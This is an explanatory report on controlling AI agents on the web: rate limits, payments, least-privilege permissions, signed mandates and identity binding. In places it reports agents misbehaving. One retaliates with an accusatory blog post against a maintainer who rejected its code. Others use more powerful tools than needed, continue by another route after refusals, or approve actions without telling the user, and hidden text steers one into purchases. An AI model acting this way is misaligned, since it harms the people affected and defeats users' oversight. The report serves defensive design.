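The method depends on each client having their own account. If Ezra logs in as herself for all four, the site gets one identifier and has the same problem as before. The method also doesn't help with pages that visitors can open without logging in, or with a person who has fifty accounts and therefore fifty identifiers. Cloudflare offers the method only to some large customers for now.

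The operator could also divide a shared allowance among its customers, since it knows which of them gave each instruction. Stockbrokers have a similar duty to set a limit for each client. Under Cloudflare's proposal, operators would have to act against abusive users whom sites report, as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to ask operators for evidence that they do this before it lists them as verified. A site would still have to trust the operator's count, and it may have little reason to trust a new company it has never dealt with.

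### Charging for each request

A site that charges per request can limit use without deciding whom to count. At a tenth of a cent per request, someone who makes 4,000 requests pays €4, whether they use one account or fifty. This advantage disappears if the site gives every account its first 100 requests free, because someone with fifty accounts would then get 5,000 free requests.

In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, a system of this kind for crawlers. A site owner can let a crawler in free, charge it a fixed price per page, or block it. The company has since begun testing a broader product, the Monetization Gateway, which can charge any caller for web pages, data or software tools.

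Both use "402 Payment Required", a code that has long been part of the web's basic protocol but was rarely used. The Gateway handles payments through x402, a standard named after that code. The agent requests a page, and the server returns the code and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a payment attached. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare checks the payment before passing the request to the site's own server, so unpaid requests don't add to that server's load. Users fund their agents' wallets by bank transfer, and Cloudflare converts the funds into stablecoins, digital money whose value follows the dollar (Fortune, 2026).

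Even a very small charge can change what people ask their agents to do. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave investors the example of an agent that reads menus from 1,000 restaurants to choose one dinner, so 999 restaurants bear a cost without gaining a customer. If each menu cost a tenth of a cent, the diner would pay €1, and many people would settle for the nearest fifty restaurants at five cents. At the same rate, Ana would pay four cents for her 40 seat maps, and a company that copied ten million pages would pay €10,000.

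But a price also favours people with more money. Suppose people occasionally return tickets to a sold-out concert, and each ticket goes to whoever checks first. An agent that checks once a minute for a day makes 1,440 requests and costs its user €1.44. An agent that checks every second makes 86,400 and costs €86.40. When a ticket appears, the faster agent will get it about 119 times out of 120. A reseller or a wealthy fan may not mind paying €86.40 a day, but few students could afford it. A flat limit of one check a minute would give everyone roughly the same chance.

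Galilee and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. A non-profit that provides data could block anyone who exceeds its rate limit unless they pay, and use the money to cover the cost of the extra load. Ordinary use would stay free. This seems a good solution for data, which doesn't run out, but on a ticket site the people who paid would still reach the returned tickets first.

Prince also expects sites to charge agents less if they state their purpose. A travel site might waive the fee for an agent planning a family holiday, because the site could advertise to that family. But unless the site could check the stated purpose, a crawler could get the same discount by claiming to plan a holiday. Charging by the request also gives sites a reason to spread information over more pages than necessary.

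Proof of work requires computing time from visitors instead of money. In the version Douceur describes, the site sends a random number, and the visitor keeps combining it with other numbers until the hash of the result ends in a set number of zeros. Requiring 20 binary zeros takes the visitor about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

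Proof of work favours people with better hardware, much as a price favours people with more money. A phone that makes a million attempts a second would need about a second per page, and a machine 1,000 times as fast could open 1,000 pages in that time. Proof of work also drains the batteries of visitors who have done nothing wrong. Unlike a payment, a solved puzzle gives the site no income to spend on servers.

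There is little public evidence on how agents respond to these charges. Prince told investors in autumn 2026 that Cloudflare had earned its first revenue from products meant to give the web a new business model, but he gave no figure. Cloudflare's paper on Ezra also gives no figure for current agent traffic, as Rijo points out. One measured case comes from finance, where message traffic from trading algorithms in Toronto fell by 30% after the regulator began charging for it. But trading firms watch their costs closely, while a person who pays a monthly subscription for an assistant may never see what its requests cost.

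### Sharing capacity only when it runs short

A flat cap applies even when a site has spare capacity. Fair queuing restricts users only when there isn't enough capacity for everyone. Network engineers developed it in the 1980s to stop one sender from crowding out others on a shared line. On a site, the server keeps a separate queue for each user and answers one request from each queue in turn, skipping empty ones.

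Suppose a small ticket site can answer 100 requests a minute. Ana's agent sends 10, another customer, Ben, sends 30 and a reseller sends 200. The server answers one request from each in turn until Ana's 10 are done, then alternates between Ben and the reseller. Once Ben's 30 are done, the reseller gets the rest of the capacity, for a total of 60 requests. The table compares this method with others, rounding to whole requests.

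| Answered in one minute | Ana | Ben | Reseller | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 4 | 13 | 83 | 0 |
| Flat cap of 30 each | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fair queuing | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Fair queuing, with the reseller using ten accounts | 8 | 8 | 83 | 0 |

Fair queuing gives Ana and Ben everything they asked for without wasting capacity. It also meets Pattison and colleagues' necessity condition for restrictions on agents, at least for server load, because the restriction ends as soon as the shortage does. But as the last row shows, the reseller's ten accounts get ten queues, and together they get as large a share as under random dropping. A site that uses fair queuing therefore still has to decide whom to count.

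The same method could help volunteers who review bug reports. If a project can check ten reports a week, its reviewers could take one from each sender in turn. If a skilled researcher found ten real bugs and only two other people sent one report each, the reviewers could check eight of the researcher's reports that week. A cap of three reports per sender would leave half of the reviewers' time unused. But an agent that sent 100 worthless reports could also take up those eight places, so reviewers would still want to put senders with a good record first.

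A site may also have reasons to limit use when it isn't busy. A crawler could copy the whole site overnight, and a site that pays its hosting company by the request would be billed for it. Tickets need a permanent limit because a sold seat, unlike server capacity, isn't available again a minute later. A reseller who buys forty seats at three in the morning leaves forty fewer for everyone who comes later.

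## How can an agent be given less power than the person it serves?

An agent in Ana's logged-in browser can do everything there that she can, so it can do a lot of damage even with very few requests. It can buy the two concert tickets, but it can also sell tickets she already owns, change the address on her account or read five years of past orders.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. That browser opened Gmail without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere. OpenAI's instructions for its cloud browser describe a prompt before each new website, so the product may have changed since. Even with that prompt, permission to visit a site is much broader than permission to buy two tickets there.

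### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the permissions an agent needs depend on how it decides to do the task. Suppose one plan for buying Ana's tickets uses only public seat maps and her saved card, while another also searches her mail for a discount code. The second plan needs access to her mail, even though the agent could buy the tickets without it.

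If $G$ is the set of permissions Ana has granted and $A(\pi)$ is the set that plan $\pi$ needs, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

$$A(\pi)\subseteq G$$

It should ask Ana for more only if it finds no such plan.

Agents don't reliably show this restraint. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark, found that models from several families used more powerful tools than they needed in ordinary work, with no attacker involved. When a request covered several items, a model might choose a tool with access to a whole collection instead of using a narrower tool once for each item. Another benchmark, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), includes instructions for the agent to try other tools at the same level before a more powerful one.

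Training can also help. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than its task needed. In a follow-up test on 400 tasks, the training reduced the rate of excess authority by 7 percentage points. They conclude that training does not replace permission checks outside the model.

### What OAuth can and can't limit

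Online services commonly make such checks with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. Suppose Ana's assistant wants to email her friend about the concert and read the reply:

1. The assistant sends Ana to her mail provider with a list of the scopes it wants, in this case "read mail" and "send mail".
2. Ana signs in on the provider's own page, reads the list, and agrees or refuses.
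3. The provider gives the assistant a token for those scopes.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and covers the operation.

The token is much safer than a password because it doesn't let the assistant close Ana's account. But the "send mail" permission covers any message to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that can ask a customer to permit transfers but can't limit the permission to sending $100 to Bob. Most such tokens also work for whoever holds them, so anyone who steals one gains the same powers as the agent.

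Developers may also have a choice of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined 517 of Google's programming interfaces. When a function accepts several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. A developer who requests more access than the task needs may never notice, because the software still works.

Narrower scopes soon become too numerous to manage. A bank that wanted a scope for every combination of 100 recipients, 20 ranges of amounts and 30 expiry dates would need 60,000 scopes. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a request state the amount and recipient directly. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own approval, and that some values, such as "a quarter of my balance", cannot be filled in beforehand.

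Ana's errand is easier, because she knows her limits before the agent starts. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system, sold by their own company, in which a grant can limit the purpose, the counterparty, the value and the period. Ana's grant might contain four limits:

| Limit | Ana's grant | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most €200 in total | Buying front-row seats for €900 |
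| Counterparty | Three ticket sites she trusts | Paying an unknown reseller |
| Time | Until Friday at 6 p.m. | Buying after she has made other plans |
| Number of uses | One purchase | Buying a second pair |

The limit needs to be on total spending, because a limit of €200 per payment would let the agent spend €2,000 in ten payments. In simulations reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment always worked when there was no total limit and never worked when there was one.

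The counterparty limit would have stopped hidden text from getting the agent to buy the €195 seats, unless the reseller was on one of the three sites. It would also exclude honest resellers, who may be the only ones still selling tickets to a popular concert.

### A signed mandate for two tickets

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records limits like these in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Ana's purchase would go like this:

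1. The assistant drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions for an order it has not yet chosen. The Checkout Mandate asks for two tickets to this concert, and the Payment Mandate allows at most €200 from a particular card. Both identify the agent that may use them and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. Ana reads the conditions on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs them.
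3. The assistant finds two seats for €190, and the ticket site sends a signed description of the order.
4. The assistant signs "closed" mandates for that order. They include a hash of the order, so nobody can change the seats or the price without breaking the match.
5. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment against her conditions before releasing a payment credential. The ticket site checks the order in the same way and completes the sale.
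6. The assistant receives signed receipts for the order and the payment, which Ana can use as evidence in a dispute.

Ordinary code, not an AI model, has to make these checks. If hidden text persuades the assistant to spend €900, the card company's software will still refuse the payment. The site doesn't need to learn Ana's spending limit, because the Payment Mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment.

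To keep a mandate to one purchase, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, even though the mandate is supposed to restrain the agent. The card company would be safer if it kept its own record of the mandates it had already accepted.

If Ana is available when the assistant finds the seats, she can approve the exact order instead. A shop that isn't sure it can meet her conditions can also require her to come back and confirm.

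AP2 is still at an early stage. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, as a pre-release. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard has contributed a related framework for recording what users approved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the customer authorised.

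### Limits on the action itself

A mandate helps the ticket site only if the agent presents one. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends four controls on any action with serious consequences: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. The site can apply these controls without knowing who or what is using the account, so they also protect it from undeclared agents.

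A cap of €500 a day on Ana's account would stop a hijacked agent from spending €5,000, although she would need an exception to buy season tickets. The confirmation could go to her banking app, but an emailed link would give no protection if the agent can read her mail. A receipt sent straight to Ana lets her spot a wrong purchase that evening instead of when her next card statement arrives.

Undo is the hardest of the four for a ticket site to offer. If every buyer could cancel free of charge within a day, a reseller could take forty seats, advertise them and return the unsold ones. The site might therefore allow each account one free cancellation, within thirty minutes of purchase. As Zhou and Zhang note, a refund can't reverse an unauthorised disclosure. If the agent sends Ana's home address to a stranger, no one can take it back, so the confirmation has to come before the agent sends it.

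Because the site can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking, customers who do everything themselves would face the same controls. That is a good reason to require confirmation only for expensive or irreversible actions. Another is that people tend to approve many of the requests they see.

### How people answer permission requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another answered only the requests that an AI model passed on to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: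 spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Design | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | All excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model screens the actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Users set their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People were least protected when they set their own rules, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Protection was significantly weaker than when people had to approve every action, but it was not significantly weaker than with AI screening after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

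These figures don't show how many people approved requests without reading them, because an approval counts the same either way. Across the three groups, 98 of the 109 people the agent asked let it call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35 of 109 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. People who clicked "yes" without reading would have approved both about equally often. Some people who approved a request probably liked an extra they hadn't asked for. The simulated day also took only a few minutes, while a real user may answer such requests for months.

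Heavy users sometimes stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files. These counts come only from cases that went wrong, so they don't show how common either problem is in everyday use.

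### Turning plain language into rules

Users would answer fewer requests if they could state an agent's limits once, in ordinary words. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect.

Broader rules are harder to translate. Yan also tested an AI model that read the descriptions of 100 unfamiliar tools and decided whether each one spent money, deleted something, and so on. It matched human reviewers' full set of labels for 69% of the tools and the main label for 90%. When Yan simulated "never" rules based on the model's labels, they failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools in the sample, so a typical set might produce fewer errors. Even so, Yan concludes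 that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Sharma and colleagues had better results with specific tasks. In their system, each service receives the user's instruction and works out what request should follow. If Ana asks her agent to pay a quarter of her $400 bank balance towards a bill, the service that makes the payment will accept $100 and query $101. The bank signs the balance, so the agent can't invent a different one. The system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' own benchmark and blocked all 634 improper requests. The researchers assume that the instruction is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully, which won't always be true of something Ana types in a hurry.

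Even a correctly recorded rule can fail to limit an agent if the agent's credential is broader than the rule. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this rule correctly but gives the agent a generic "send mail" credential. The mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so it would deliver any message to anyone.

### Would users choose agents with fewer restrictions?

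One objection to all these limits is that users will prefer agents without them. An agent that stops because a booking fee raises the price to €201 is annoying, and a less restricted competitor would have bought the tickets.

Many people give blanket approval, which seems to support the objection. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Yan's participants chose "never" for 16 rules and "allow" for 10. They seem to dislike the interruptions, and a mandate that Ana signs once avoids most of them.

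Ana also can't easily choose a well-restricted agent, because the options are poor. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents mostly relied either on frequent approval requests or on an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. With Claude set to "Needs approval", the reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling the user. Participants in Yan's study felt highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. If users can't tell which agent protects them better, competition will give operators little reason to improve that protection.

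Shops and card companies can change this by refusing payments that lack a suitable mandate. The €201 problem would remain, but Ana could set her ceiling at €210 or have the assistant ask her about small differences.

### Harm within the limits

Permissions can't prevent harm from actions they allow. If Ana doesn't restrict the sellers, the €195 seats satisfy every condition in her mandate even if they are behind a pillar. She could add a condition about the view, but she can't foresee every way to buy bad tickets.

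Refusing one action may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on by another method and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. An agent that finds a safer method is doing what the user wants, but a permission system that checks one action at a time may not be able to distinguish a safer method from a way around the refusal.

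Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Suppose Ana lets her assistant read her notes and write to sellers. She has noted that she would pay up to €200 and is free only on Saturday. If the assistant mentions both facts while bargaining, the seller has no reason to accept less, even though Ana permitted each action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links a new request to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence. Such a screen could warn Ana, before the assistant writes to the seller, that the message would reveal her highest price.

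## How can an agent's actions be tied to someone who answers for them?

No set of permissions will rule out every harmful thing an agent could do, so the people it affects need to be able to reach someone who can stop it. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code of matplotlib, free software that many scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and he had nobody to contact who could stop it.

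The agent later posted an apology, but Shambaugh still couldn't tell who ran it. The agent used an account on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and opening an account there takes little more than an email address. Days later, someone claiming to be the operator contacted him anonymously and said they hadn't told the agent to write the post or read it before it was published. He couldn't check either statement.

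If Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he could have asked the operator to take the post down instead of having to defend himself in public. Knowing the name would not have stopped the agent from writing the post, but an operator who expected such a request might have supervised the agent more closely.

### Four separate claims

When Ana's assistant orders two concert tickets, the ticket site may want evidence for any of four claims.

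| Claim | Evidence the site could accept | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This is software | The agent declares itself, or uses an entrance reserved for agents | Who runs it |
| This operator runs it | A signature that only the operator can produce | Which customer sent it |
| This user sent it | A credential linking the agent to Ana | What she asked it to do |
| This user authorised this act | Ana's own signature on the terms | Whether she read them carefully |

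Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. The operator's signature would be genuine even if a thief had taken over Ana's account with that operator. Ana may also have sent the agent only to look at prices. The third claim can also be false without a thief. Agent Community, a forum for people who build agents, describes an agent that picked the wrong identity from a shared browser session. If Ana's browser is logged in to both her own account and her employer's, her assistant could charge the tickets to the company.

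Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, built an internal system that checks together the user, the software acting for her, the limits of that software's authority and the request. This is easier within one company that controls every service involved than on a ticket site that has never dealt with Ana's operator.

Governments have the same problem. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of existing public systems by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to establish on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone is allowed to represent a company. She said a way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built". This is one specialist's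 judgement, but it matches the table, where each claim is harder to prove than the one before.

### What identity binding adds

An agent is not a legal entity, so a court can't fine it and a customer can't sue it. Identity binding gives them a person or company to pursue instead. Chan and colleagues expect binding to make misuse riskier for the person responsible, make strangers more willing to deal with an agent because they can seek a remedy, and make existing law easier to apply. For example, a binding could help show that an agent made a contract on Ana's behalf.

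Linking an agent's actions to a person can be useful even if that person isn't wholly to blame. When an employee's agent makes a mistake, a manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both may share the responsibility. An investigator can start from a record that names all of them.

It is an open question how much of an agent's activity should be linked to an identity. Chan and colleagues think linking every mouse click is probably infeasible, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. For a ticket site, the natural group is the order. Somebody may well need Ana's name if a payment is disputed, but probably not for forty views of a seat map.

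Platforms will probably decide how quickly agents are tied to people who answer for them. Ride-hailing companies verify their drivers because passengers would otherwise hesitate to get in, and a marketplace for agents' services has a similar reason to show that a person answers for each agent. Platforms also want to prevent fraud. In one case Chan and colleagues cite, a man took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. The technical change could be small, since people already use one Google account to log in to many unrelated sites.

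Existing logins aren't enough to tie every agent to a person, though. Many sites identify their users only by a pseudonym, and two agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable way to authenticate the people behind them. Binding an agent to a person also requires someone to collect and keep personal data, which thieves can steal. The loss of anonymity could expose people to harassment or deter whistleblowers. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues don't recommend binding for every use of agents.

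### An identifier for each agent

A related proposal is the agent ID, a unique identifier for one agent instance that can also carry information such as certificates or the identity of whoever answers for it. Suppose Ana's search agent splits its job among five sub-agents, and one of them starts flooding a ticket site. To the site, it is an unfamiliar visitor. An ID linking the sub-agent to its parent would show where the task came from and let the site suspend only that instance. The access tokens sites issue today can't do this across services because each works with only one service, and network addresses are reassigned too often to serve as IDs.

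IDs create risks of their own. If a log of one agent's visits leaks, an attacker can learn which sites it relies on and plant hidden instructions there. An attacker can also steal an ID and use it to pose as the agent.

A genuine ID may not always identify the same software. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, lets the agent earn a good reputation, then secretly replaces its model with a malicious one. They propose tying the identifier to a fingerprint of the model and monitoring whether its behaviour still matches. It seems hard to tell a malicious swap from a routine upgrade by behaviour alone, since both change what the agent does. The problem mainly affects reputation and certificates. If the identifier also leads to a known company, that company remains answerable whichever model it was running.

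### Three tokens for two tickets

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out a way to prove the third claim and much of the fourth. Their scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. It relies on an OpenID Provider, a service such as Google that authenticates people and confirms their identity to other sites. Ana's purchase would need three tokens:

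1. **User ID token:** Ana signs in to her provider, which issues a signed token with information about her. It is the same kind of token that an ordinary login uses today.
2. **Agent ID token:** Ana registers her assistant with the provider, or its operator does so automatically when she sets it up. This token holds the assistant's identifier and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. **Delegation token:** Ana signs a statement that this assistant may buy two tickets to this concert for at most €200, until Friday at 6 p.m. It includes a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent.

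The assistant presents all three tokens to the ticket site. The site checks Ana's signature and confirms with the provider that the first two tokens are genuine. It checks that the delegation token refers to those two and hasn't expired, and that Ana hasn't withdrawn it. Then it compares the order with her limits. If another company's agent copied the delegation token, the site would find that the agent ID didn't match.

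The agent's token can also help prevent mistakes by describing what the agent can do. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI assistant logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to use everything in the patient's record. But the agent can read only text and misses a specialist's video. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the available information. A token that described the agent as text-only would have let the portal request that a human watch the video.

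To use the scheme, Ana needs a way to sign the delegation token herself, which most people's ordinary logins don't provide. The token also shows only that she permitted a kind of purchase, so, like a mandate, it could still cover the €195 seats.

Some companies now offer proof that a person approved a specific action by an agent. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. A participating site can refuse to complete an order until it receives evidence that a verified person approved it. The agent shows the proposed action to the user, who approves it with a biometric check such as a fingerprint. A hardware-protected key then signs the terms together with the user's identity.

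The evidence is reliable only if the screen shows her the terms accurately. An agent under an attacker's influence might describe the seats as "best available, €195" and leave out the pillar. The site could reduce this risk by writing the description itself and having her device display it unchanged.

### How an operator signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is further along than either of these schemes and proves less. It lets an agent attach a signature to its requests so that a site can tell which operator they came from. The process has three steps:

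1. **Publish a key:** The operator creates a matching pair of digital keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at an address on its own website.
2. **Sign the request:** When the agent asks for a page, its software uses the private key to sign details of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting and a time at which the signature expires. It also tells the site where to find the public key.
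3. **Check the signature:** The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

Any program can identify itself as OpenAI's browser, but it needs access to OpenAI's private key to produce a signature that passes this check. The expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a copied signature.

The signature identifies the operator but not Ana. If 10,000 people use the same cloud agent to visit the ticket site, all of their requests can carry a signature from the same key. Lee points out in *The age of agents* that bots used to take direction only from their owners, while agents also take it from individual users. Knowing who owns a search crawler is therefore enough to establish who answers for it, but with a shared agent the site also needs to know which user directed it.

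When Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, signs an agent's request, the signature shows that the request came through Browserbase. Browserbase says that signing will also let it "assert the good intentions" of those agents, but a signature can't show intentions, and Browserbase may not know what its customer's customer intends. Browserbase compares the signature to a passport, but it identifies the company that carries the request, which is closer to the airline than to the traveller.

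The key doesn't necessarily lead to a legal identity either. Anyone can register a web address and publish a key there, so the check proves only control of that address. That is enough for a large company, since everyone knows where to send a complaint. For an unfamiliar address, someone still has to find out who owns it. Web Bot Auth therefore supplies the link in identity binding but leaves others to authenticate the person or company.

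### Acting on one bad customer

Cloudflare's Trusted Agent Delegation proposal of November 2026 is meant to supply what the signature lacks. It starts from Cloudflare's "Intermediation Principle", which holds that the relationship between a site and its users, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation", as Rijo quotes it. If a site could refuse a customer who visited in person, it should also be able to refuse her when she sends an agent.

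The proposal's four levels of user identification, described earlier as possible units for rate limits, also determine how precisely a site can respond to abuse. With no identifier, as in the example of Ezra, a site can stop one abusive customer only by blocking the whole agent. A session identifier lets the site end a single visit, though the customer can start another. An account identifier lets it recognise the same customer next time. A unique identifier, such as a government ID, lets it recognise her even if she opens a new account or moves to a different operator.

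The operator's part is to act on the abuse that sites report, since it can suspend a customer whom the site can't name. Public opinion seems to favour this too. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, 65% would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud, according to Biometric Update. For now, sites bear most of the burden.

A site needs a way to tell whether the operator has done what it agreed to do. Suppose the ticket site reports 40 abusive visits. With session-level identifiers, every visit gets a new one, so the site can't tell whether the operator suspended those customers or ignored the report. With account-level identifiers, the site can check whether the same ones appear a month later. An operator could evade this check by quietly giving the customers new identifiers, but a steady rate of abuse from that operator would be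 a good reason to suspect it had done so. Cloudflare has not said when it will start asking operators for evidence of their controls.

The proposal covers agents hosted somewhere other than the user's device. It might not have covered an agent like MJ Rathbun, which nobody has traced to a hosting company that would answer for it.

### How many agents identify themselves?

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by academic researchers in February 2026, surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published the stable browser names and network addresses that a site would need to recognise them. The Index relies largely on company documentation, so some of the 21 may identify themselves anyway, and several products have changed since. But site owners also depend on documentation to know what to look for.

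More operators are applying for recognition. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week. Payment networks have given operators another reason to sign their agents' requests. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Web Bot Auth underlies both Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which help shops tell customers' agents from malicious bots.

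None of this shows what share of agents' visits is identifiable. One entry in the directory may represent a crawler that reads a few hundred pages a day or an assistant with a million users. Traffic studies don't show the share either, because the "undeclared" requests in Cloudflare's crawler data came only from crawlers the company had already verified, and sites may count agents in users' own browsers as people. The published figures are consistent with either a small or a very large share of undeclared agents.

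### Standards in progress

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards, has not finished a standard for any of this. Cloudflare says it will help refine Web Bot Auth at the IETF, and its coalition intends to bring the IETF well-defined problems about users' identities. Rijo notes that the coalition has not named its members.

Many other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless someone renews them. Sharif's *Agent Identity Framework* (2026), for example, dates from August and expires in February 2027. IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), a draft from April, traces every delegation back to a "human identity root", the person ultimately responsible for the agent. The root is a role, not a universal ID number, so different systems could fill it in different ways. Neither draft is a standard,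 and a company that cites one shouldn't imply that it is.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 paper on the identity and authorisation of agents drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents wanted to extend existing standards, though some wanted to start afresh. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of project.

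NIST has also decided to study agents that serve consumers as well as those inside companies, so its work now covers Ana's case. It is starting with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated a task to them. These requirements roughly match the first three claims. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has set up a focus group on the same questions and scheduled its first in-person meeting for November 30 in Paris.

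### When only honest agents identify themselves

Signing requests makes an agent easy to block, and a dishonest operator can avoid this by leaving out the signature and posing as a person, since people don't sign their requests. The rules would then mainly burden the agents that cause the least trouble. Agent Community reports that anti-bot checks already turn away legitimate agents whose users have authorised them, and that OAuth gives those agents no way to signal that authorisation.

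The strength of this objection depends on how sites treat agents that declare themselves. Suppose an agent's users want to visit 100 shops, of which 20 ban all agents, ten admit only declared agents, and 70 admit any agent. A declared agent loses access to 20 shops. An undeclared agent loses access to 30 if it is always detected, but only 15 on average if it is detected half the time, so hiding is better at that rate. Declaring becomes the better choice when shops detect undeclared agents more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is lower if fewer shops ban all agents. If ten shops banned all agents and 20 admitted only declared ones, declaring would be better at any detection rate above one-third.

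Sites therefore weaken their identification rules by using them mainly to keep agents out. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's proposal, argues that agents that follow the rules need more access, because users will otherwise switch to agents that ignore them. His employer gains if sites adopt its system, but his reasoning about users' incentives is sound.

A site can also give agents less reason to hide. It can hold every unidentified visitor to a limit designed for people and give signed agents a higher one, much as Wikimedia does for authenticated bots. An undeclared agent then gets the same limit as an anonymous person, which might be 120 requests an hour on a ticket site. For expensive or irreversible acts, the site can ask everyone for proof of identity, just as it can for confirmation, so an agent would gain nothing by posing as a person.

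Some agents can still do damage without anything the site withholds. MJ Rathbun needed only an ordinary account and a place to publish. Requiring proof of identity for every blog post would have stopped it, but would also have restricted free expression in a way few people would accept. A host that kept a verified contact for accounts it knew to be automated could at least have passed on Shambaugh's complaint.

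### Who decides which agents to trust?

A site that receives a valid signature from an unknown operator still has to decide what to do with it. Most site owners won't investigate hundreds of operators, so they will use somebody else's list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's list is centralised, and calls the listing process quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for everyone else. An operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes it if that traffic goes quiet.

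The traffic threshold is a particular problem for small operators. An agent that Ana runs on her own laptop to buy tickets twice a year will never send enough requests to qualify, however well it behaves. A new company may need to be on the list to attract the users whose traffic would qualify it.

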